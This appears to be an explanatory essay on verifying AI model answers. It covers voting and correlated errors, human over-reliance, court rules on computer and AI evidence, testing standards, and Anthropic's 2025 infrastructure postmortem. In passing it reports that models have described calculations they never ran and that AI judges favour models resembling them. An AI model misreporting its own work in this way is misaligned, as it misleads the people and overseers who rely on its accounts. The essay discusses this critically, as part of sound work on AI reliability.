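A check of this kind needs a specification, and it has to take less work than producing the answer and be more trustworthy than the method that produced it. Even in mathematics, checking can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic had Claude write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

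Many everyday requests have a part that software can check and a part that it can't:

| Request | What software can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | Whether the solution satisfies it | Whether it is the right equation |
| Plan a work rota | Whether anyone has two shifts at once | Whether the staff will think it fair |
| Find a quotation in a report | Whether the words appear there | Whether the context changes their meaning |
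| Plan a train journey | Whether the trains run and connect | Whether the traveller would prefer another route |
| Write a letter of condolence | The recipient's name and the length | Nearly everything |

Developers often use another language model to judge an assistant's answers, and even an imperfect judge can help. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge rejects 80% of its wrong answers but also 10% of its right ones. Of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 830, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%, but someone has to deal with the 170 rejected answers, more than half of which were right.

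Real judges have often done worse than this. In *JudgeBench*, a 2024 test by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, a model had to choose between a right and a subtly wrong answer to a difficult question. OpenAI's GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance, and o1-preview chose correctly about three times in four. Current models are surely better at such questions, since a model that can solve a problem can compare its own solution with the two answers. But a judge that works this way is no more reliable than the assistant, and will tend to fail on the same hard problems.

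A judge also does badly when it lacks the facts. In Gurram's tampering experiment, models without the correct values missed most of the extra errors.

Asking the same judge to check an answer twenty times is much weaker than running twenty rounds of Freivalds's test. Each round of the test has at least a 50% chance of catching a wrong matrix product, whatever happened in earlier rounds, but a judge that has missed an error once will probably miss it again.

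Even a weak model becomes more useful when its answers can be checked exactly, because it can keep trying until one passes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a model try to fix a set of real software bugs and used tests to check the results. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each, and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the researchers had to choose among the answers by majority vote or with a scoring model. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although further attempts kept producing right answers to more of the problems.

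### When does a majority vote help?

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If p is 10%, this comes to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a shared misunderstanding, so that on 5% of questions all three are wrong together. On the other 95%, each model errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%. The majority is then wrong on

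$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.008 \approx 5.8\%$$

of questions. Adding voters makes the difference larger:

| Number of voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding more voters cannot bring the last column below 5%. Voting is safer when a question has many possible wrong answers, because voters who make mistakes independently will often choose different ones. Shared errors then make up an even larger share of the mistakes that remain.

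### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers borrowed voting from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that physical parts wear out independently, so a spare will probably still work when the first part fails. Software fails because of design mistakes instead, and two programmers may make the same one.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million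 random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

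In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so having taken the same class can't explain the shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they can disagree in borderline cases. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

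Voting would still have helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, two or more programs in a randomly chosen group of three would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, which is 19 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

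The experiment was limited to short programs for a single problem, and most of the programmers had little experience. Supporters of voting criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. The original paper advised against relying on voting where lives are at stake until there was more evidence, but it did not conclude that voting never works.

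Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that ran two programs to control the wing flaps and disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much, because the aircraft could land safely without it. Swedish railways turned the signals red when two programs disagreed. A company could have two models answer each customer and send disagreements to an employee. This would catch every error that only one model made, but not errors they shared.

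The main objection to N-version programming used to be cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Getting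 answers from three leading companies' models may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

The overlap also affects models used as judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that these judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote helps only if its errors vary from run to run. If a model has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any question, the majority of eleven answers will almost always be right. Voting doesn't help if the model always fails on the same 10% of questions, and it would not have corrected Claude's gene lists in Riasat's experiment either.

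For some calculations, a program can make its errors independent by changing the question. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes work by Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld on correcting programs this way. Suppose a program multiplies whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, as an odometer does, and it is wrong for 1% of all pairs, including the pair x and y that you need. You can pick random numbers r and s and use

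$$xy = rs + r(y-s) + (x-r)s + (x-r)(y-s)$$

Each of the four products on the right involves a random pair, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 4%. If you do this three times, with new random numbers each time, and take the majority answer, the chance of a wrong answer is below 0.5%, even though the program always gets x times y wrong.

Nobody knows how to split an ordinary question into random ones whose answers can be combined into the answer you want. The nearest substitute is to reword the question. Faghih and colleagues found that models switched between right and wrong answers more often when a question was reworded than when it was repeated. A vote across several wordings should therefore catch some errors that a vote across repeated runs would miss, but every wording still goes to the same model.

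### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) describes how Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that chose the right move 99.8% of the time would typically make a mistake within the first few hundred moves.

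The researchers split the task into single moves. For each move they gave the model only the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, so that earlier text could not confuse it. They then asked repeatedly until one move was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right move wins with probability

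$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If p is 99.8% and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 120 million moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is less than 1%. The researchers required a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and every move was correct. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong and that its errors might not be independent.

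The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because each move has exactly one right answer, the strategy is known in advance, and the task divides into tiny steps. A program of a few lines also solves the puzzle perfectly without voting. Most of an assistant's work is harder to divide, and someone has to choose the steps before the models can vote on them.

The method also requires the model to be right more often than wrong at every step. If the model chose the right move only 40% of the time in some position, and the same wrong move otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead would reduce its chance of getting that move right to 23%.

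## How far do people and courts take a machine's answer on trust?

When software can't check an assistant's answer, the reader is the last safeguard. In experiments, few readers rejected wrong answers. Courts face the same problem with more at stake, and some have written down when to accept a machine's output.

### Who follows wrong advice?

People can go wrong by trusting a machine too little as well as too much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which participants saw one AI assessment based on a photograph and another based on specifications, sorts their decisions into four kinds:

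| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| Person overrides the AI | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability a. If a person follows right advice with probability c and overrides wrong advice with probability o, then

$$P(\text{person is right}) = a\,c + (1-a)\,o$$

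Someone who always follows advice that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. Someone who rejects a fifth of it at random is right only 74% of the time, because most of the rejected advice was correct. A person who catches half the wrong answers and rejects one right answer in twenty still reaches only 90.5%. General suspicion therefore makes people less accurate, and they need some way to recognise the wrong answers.

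*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether explanations and sources provide one. When the model's answer was wrong, participants still gave the right answer this often:

| | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 21.8% | 31.8% |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 23.1% |

When the model gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, people got nearly four in five questions wrong. They did better with sources, and also spent longer on the task, especially when the model was wrong, which suggests that some of them read the sources. Accuracy was lower with an explanation than without one, whether or not there were sources. The researchers suspect that the qualities that make an explanation clear and compelling also lead people to rely on it too much.

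Sources improve users' overall accuracy only modestly. If a model is wrong on a tenth of questions and sources raise users' accuracy on those questions by ten percentage points, their overall accuracy rises by one point.

An AI's stated certainty seems to affect people only slightly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), around 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI. They rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their ratings differed even less between right advice (5.8) and wrong advice (5.7). Explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not detectably change these ratings.

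Reacting more strongly to a model's stated certainty would help people only if models were less certain when they were wrong. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests, most agents' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. A standing warning that an assistant can make mistakes is even less informative, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong.

An assistant could also show users where its runs disagree. Participants in the 2025 experiment treated inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign of unreliability, so users might well react the same way to two conflicting answers. But this would expose only errors that vary between runs. Claude gave the same wrong list of genes ten times in Riasat's experiment, and a user who saw all ten would probably have trusted it more.

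### Are people more trusting of assistants than of calculators?

In LaCour and colleagues' calculator experiments, between 7% and 61% of students became suspicious of a false answer. This range isn't comparable with the 22% who answered correctly despite a language model's bare wrong answer, because LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious even if they only retyped the calculation. A student who doubts that a grandmother is 114 can also subtract the years by hand, whereas someone who doubts a model's answer to a question of fact may have no way to find the right one and will then still answer wrongly.

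Participants' prior experience also differs between experiments. LaCour's students had never used the calculator before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave people four introductory questions, with feedback, on which an adviser (either GPT-5 or another participant) argued for the right answer all four times or only twice. Someone who has just seen an adviser fail twice will presumably treat its next piece of advice more carefully than a newcomer would.

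Researchers would have to give people the same wrong answers to the same questions through both machines to find out which one they trust more. Comparisons within each experiment are safer. In both cases, people did better when they had something to check the answer against, either what they knew about the ages of grandmothers or a source they could read.

### "The computer is always right"

Since 1999, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (SCL, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, 2025). Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer had been operating properly and that improper use had not made the evidence inaccurate (Harris, 2025). Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended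 doing so, partly because it thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or due to wrong data.

Courts presume that a machine was working properly because many cases involve emails, phone records or card payments, and calling an engineer to vouch for every machine would be expensive and usually pointless. But the Law Commission was too hopeful that errors would be obvious. The Pentium's wrong quotients looked much like right ones, and so did the faulty accounts that the Post Office used to prosecute its own branch managers.

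Those accounts came from Horizon, a Fujitsu system that sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There were 90 convictions in the 11 years before that, so the rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in May 2024.

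A sudden rise like that might have suggested that the software was at fault, but each court was trying only one defendant. The presumption allows a defendant to show that the computer was faulty, but the people best placed to find a fault in Horizon worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, conclude that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable.

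Even very good software can generate many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches settle their accounts every month, and the software invents a large shortfall in one account out of 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time but produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If staff steal money in another 12 cases a year, half of the shortfalls are false. Courts see only those 24 cases, so the 99.99% figure is almost no help in deciding them.

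The meaning of "operating correctly" is also unclear. Every faulty Pentium operated as Intel had built it. A language model that invents a legal precedent is choosing likely tokens, as it always does. The presumption that a model was operating correctly could therefore be true and still give no reason to believe its answer.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the law on computer evidence in criminal proceedings. Its *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* summarises the current presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show that it isn't. Computer Weekly reported justice minister Sarah Sackman's warning that a blanket "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could have a devastating effect on people's lives.

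A year later the presumption was still in force. In February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. The campaign group JUSTICE supported the amendment in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). By the next debate, on 10 March, members expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. They welcomed this but thought it would leave the presumption in place (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Kidron called the rule change a "quick fix" and asked how someone could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Lord Beamish said the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that branches used before Horizon. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that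 work is under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

### A proposed American rule

In the United States, the argument is about machine evidence offered without an expert witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If an expert relies on an AI tool, the court can examine the tool under this rule.

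A party might have someone who isn't an expert present a machine's result. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover that witness. The law firm Proskauer cites another example from the committee's papers, an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

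The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed.

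Of the 59 written comments, only 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns on legal policy, pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers an ordinary computer printout. Others thought the exemption was too vague. A thermometer is presumably a simple instrument, but a modern breath tester contains software, and the phrase leaves unclear how much software a simple instrument can contain.

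Other critics thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association argued that the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Department of Justice said the problem had not yet appeared in court, but Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. Some also feared that describing how to present AI evidence without an expert would invite people to do it. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

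In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. It replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough. The new version also does not cover facts that courts can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps, an example the committee's reporter gave.

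The new wording also has problems. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, so a spreadsheet that recommends whether to approve a loan might fit.

The committee did not republish the draft and planned to hear first from engineers and trial lawyers in October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of a rule in November.

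### Instrument or expert?

These disputes reflect a choice between validating a type of source once, as engineers do with instruments, and examining each of its answers, as lawyers do with experts. Once engineers have shown that a model of radar gun measures speed to within a known error, a court only needs to know that the particular gun was in good order and that the officer used it properly. Lawyers ask an expert which facts each opinion depends on, which method led to it, and whether another explanation fits.

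The best argument for treating an assistant as an instrument is that testing it reveals more than questioning it. Nobody could have found the Pentium's division fault by asking the chip to justify a quotient. Testers can give a model thousands of questions with known answers, more than any human expert has time to answer. A model's explanation of its reasoning is much weaker evidence, since models have described calculations they never ran. Explanations may even do harm, as they seem to have done in the 2025 experiment.

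This argument depends on validating a fixed type of system, but a company may change an assistant's model, system prompt or tools without telling anyone. Under the committee's note to the revised rule, courts consider whether someone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. Those circumstances are speeds and weather for a radar gun, but an assistant accepts any question, so the one at issue in court may be unlike anything in the tests.

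The main reason to treat an assistant as an expert witness is that its answer is often an opinion about one set of facts, and good average accuracy doesn't show whether those facts were complete. For example, a model that leaves the deposit out of a car loan calculation gives a wrong answer even if it uses a validated calculator. In some ways a model is easier to question than a person, because the other side could run it again with the missing fact restored, or with the question worded ten different ways, without the first answer influencing the later ones.

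However, a model's reply under questioning is new text that might not reveal why it gave its first answer. The model is not under oath and has no professional reputation to lose. Every courtroom may also use the same model, so a mistake that would undermine one human expert's cases could undermine thousands.

Furman's committee accepts that an AI process can't be cross-examined. In its note, the committee suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, which is close to the opposite of the English presumption. For a system that nobody can explain, the note would let an expert describe how it was trained and use validation studies to show that it rarely errs. So although the draft borrows its tests from the rule on experts, the witness would be vouching for the AI system as they would for an instrument.

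Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would treat a model's statements as hearsay, meaning second-hand statements repeated in court by a witness. He writes in his abstract that nothing in current American rules squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). The hearsay rule would normally exclude this testimony if the officer had heard the same conclusion from a neighbour. Lord Arbuthnot likewise told the House of Lords that evidence derived from a computer is hearsay (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions*, 2026).

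Furman's committee objects that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which is impossible when the statement comes from an AI. But courts also admit some hearsay without cross-examination, such as routine business records, because of how people produced it. Bellin's proposal would exclude AI statements by default and leave courts to work out which ones deserve a similar exception. That seems a better starting point than a presumption of correctness, though courts would still have to decide what evidence of reliability is enough.

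Owens's evidence to the committee suggests that whether to apply the tests for experts should depend on the task, not the product. Investigators use Cellebrite's software to copy the contents of a phone. A plain copy may need no expert, because anyone can compare it with the phone. If investigators then feed the messages into an AI tool that infers who was close to whom, Owens would apply the tests for experts. A laboratory could validate the copying on a thousand phones with known contents. To validate the inferences in the same way, it would need a thousand groups of people who resembled the group on trial and whose real relationships were already known.

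## Who sets standards, publishes errors and recalls faulty products?

A court can ask whether anyone has validated an assistant, but someone must first do that work. For processors, much of it is already done. A committee wrote the floating-point standard, manufacturers publish lists of known faults, and they learned from the Pentium recall that playing down a fault can be expensive. Assistants have equivalents for most of these, but the equivalents are recent and mostly voluntary.

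### Standards without a pass mark

NIST, the US standards agency, is writing guidance on how to test language models. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, that companies may choose to adopt. The agency concedes that consistent practices for such tests "are only beginning to emerge." Researchers at Princeton sent NIST their findings on the reliability of agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

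A second NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and always gets the same 80 right. Its score on those 100 questions is exactly 80%. But if the questions are a sample of all the similar ones someone might ask, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. An analyst who treated the results as 1,000 independent answers would report 2.5 points. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that keep the two sources of variation apart. In the simplest version, the probability p that a model with ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly is given by

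$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

A model with an ability of 2 would get a question of difficulty 0 right 88% of the time and one of difficulty 2 right half the time. NIST tested the method on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

NIST has also started testing models itself, on questions that their makers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text. In the 1990s, NIST could publish its statistical datasets with the answers because statistics packages aren't trained on published text, whereas a language model may well have memorised the answers during training.

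None of this guidance sets a minimum acceptable score. The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, for which it refers readers to AI 800-2, METR, and Rabanser and colleagues.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certificate under it applies to the organisation and does not guarantee that any given share of answers will be right. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 gives guidance on methods for testing AI, including metamorphic testing, but sets no minimum result that a system must achieve.

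The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer to setting a pass mark. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their makers to state that accuracy in the instructions, much as HP did for the HP-35. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, must turn such phrases into technical requirements, but they missed their first deadline, in April 2025.

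It would be unfair to expect these bodies to set a single acceptable error rate for all assistants. IEEE 754 can require the correctly rounded quotient because every division has one, but the right error rate for an assistant depends on whether it suggests film titles or drug doses, so the buyer has to choose it. A shared method of measuring errors at least lets buyers compare the figures that companies report.

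### How much evidence does a tool need?

Aircraft and car makers have long had to decide how far to trust software that helps them write other software. Their rules depend first on the harm a tool's mistakes could do and whether a later step would catch them.

In aviation, the standard for tools is DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. A team must *qualify* a tool, meaning show that it deserves trust for a particular job, if the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The amount of evidence then depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the aircraft's software is. There are five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

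| What a faulty tool could do | If the software's failure could be catastrophic | If its failure would be minor |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, after the team dropped other steps because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with the other steps still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's developers have to work about as rigorously as developers of flight-control software. At TQL-5, the team mainly has to state what the tool should do and show that it does so in the team's own set-up.

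A compiler can introduce errors directly into an aircraft's software, which suggests that it should be qualified at TQL-1. In practice, teams seldom qualify compilers, because DO-178C already requires them to test the compiled program. Those tests check for errors introduced by the compiler as well as those made by the programmer. For the most critical software, the team must also examine any machine code that doesn't correspond directly to the source code.

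Car makers reach a similar result through ISO 26262. An engineer asks whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, the engineer judges how likely later steps are to catch the problem. If the engineer has high confidence that they will, the tool is at confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence puts it at level 2, and anything less at level 3. For example, a compiler for a brake controller is at level 3 unless the team tests the compiled code thoroughly, which puts it at level 1.

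At level 3, the standard can accept a good record of past use for less critical functions, provided that the earlier use was comparable and someone kept track of the faults. For brakes or steering, it puts more weight on testing the tool against its requirements or developing it to a safety standard. The past use behind most people's trust in calculators would not qualify, because nobody kept track of the faults.

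Suppose the team has a coding assistant write part of the brake controller. If engineers review every line and test the result as they would a colleague's work, the assistant needs no more qualification than the compiler. But this relies on careful review. If 2% of the functions the assistant writes contain a serious fault and the later steps catch 95% of those functions, one function in 1,000 ends up faulty. If the assistant writes so much code that reviewers start skimming and catch only 80%, the rate rises to four in 1,000.

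If the same assistant also writes the tests, it may misread a requirement and produce code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong, like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment that shared a fault. The team can no longer be confident of catching such errors, so the assistant moves towards level 3. It would then have to pass validation, and nobody knows how to validate an assistant to a very low failure rate.

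The same assistant may need much less evidence if it only reviews code that people have written and tested, because it can then miss errors but not add any. How often it misses them can depend on the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in the company's coding product that got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later reran its review tool on the faulty change with the surrounding code supplied, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is a good reason to tie a qualification to one version of a tool, though a single bug can't establish which model is the better reviewer.

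### Errata for a chip and for an assistant

Intel's list of errata, or design faults, for its Core Series 3 processors grew from 33 in the first edition in April to 37 by July (Intel, 2026). Each entry describes the problem, its possible effects and any workaround. Intel has fixed one fault and has no plans to fix the other 36.

Some of the errata are minor. One USB port may send 15 signals in a burst instead of the 16 the specification calls for, but the receiving device needs only two. Several errata concern counters that programmers use to measure speed. Others are more serious. The computer may freeze when it wakes from a sleep state if the processor is below 5°C and a particular voltage is low. Another fault makes a decompression unit return a non-deterministic value for the number of bytes it has processed. None of the errata titles mentions faulty arithmetic.

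Intel tells designers to assume that every fault it lists for a version of a chip is present in every chip of that version. Designers can then work around the faults, including those Intel will never fix. Intel keeps adding to the list after people have bought the chips. By the 32nd edition of the list for its 12th-generation processors (Intel, 2025), the numbering had risen from 24 to 82 in just under four years.

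Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is the closest equivalent to an errata list for an assistant. It describes three overlapping faults, all outside the model itself, that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the company's servers started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how the servers shared work made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong machines. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same machine, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding product, had at least one message misrouted.

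The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious mistakes appeared in code.

The third was in a compiler, and it resembles the problem Kahan complained about in the 1990s. The model computed the probability of each token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could run some steps in 32 bits, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified case, one step records the highest probability as 0.4010, but the 16-bit format stores it as 0.4004. If a later step searches the 16-bit list for tokens with a probability of at least 0.4010, it discards the most likely token.

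In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its system sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens, which could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether the routine failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The company switched to an exact routine and accepted a small loss of speed.

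Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) cites criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of unit tests. The published test for the compiler fault only printed results for a person to look at.

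### What could users have noticed?

A misrouted request was much harder to recognise than a Thai word in an English sentence, because it produced an ordinary-looking answer that might be a bit worse than usual. Suppose Claude normally failed on 10% of a company's requests and on 20% of those that went to the wrong machine. In the worst hour, the overall failure rate would have risen to 11.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would have needed to check about 6,000 answers from before the change and another 6,000 from that hour. In early August, when the rate would have been 10.08%, it would have needed about 2.2 million answers from each period.

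Customers could have tried comparing two suppliers, as Nicely compared a Pentium with a 486, because Amazon and Google also offer Claude and the second and third faults didn't affect their services. An exact comparison was impossible, though, because Claude's answers varied even without a fault. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could also fail on one request and work on the next.

Users could complain, and many did. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. The log described two of the faults by 9 September, five weeks after the first began, and the full account followed on 17 September.

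| | Intel's errata list | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every chip of a stated version | Some requests to named models between stated dates |
| When it appeared | While most of the faults were still present | After the company had dealt with them |
| Can users reproduce the fault? | Often, under the stated conditions | No |
| What it lets users do | Avoid the fault or use a workaround | Recheck work from those dates |

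The last row shows the account's main weakness as a list of errata. HP's card let owners try the faulty inputs and see whether their own calculations were at risk. Someone who used Claude for a report on 31 August 2025 can learn that up to 16% of requests in one hour were misrouted, but can't find out whether their own requests were among them.

Assistants are easier to recall than calculators. Most HP-35 owners never sent their calculators back, while a company that hosts a model can restore the previous version for everyone at once, as Anthropic did. However, the company can't withdraw answers that people have copied into contracts and programs.

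### Can a customer keep the same version?

A chip's circuits don't change after sale, but its maker can change how it behaves through firmware. Intel's list of faults in its 12th-generation processors marks some as fixed, including one that could make the processor load out-of-date data. The owner can still look up which firmware version is installed.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer developers something similar by selling access to dated versions of their hosted models. OpenAI advises developers to name a dated version in their software so that an update doesn't change its behaviour. These versions are eventually retired, however. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It has also promised to preserve the parameters of those models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't guarantee that customers can keep using them.

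Sixty days is a short time to validate a replacement model. Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 answers takes 3,000 tests without a failure. One person spending ten minutes on each answer could check about 2,000 in sixty days. Aircraft, by comparison, stay in service for decades. A company that needs the same model for years can download one with open weights and run it on its own computers, where nobody else can retire it.

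People who use a finished product, such as a chat application, have less control. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 overnight, and brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after they objected.

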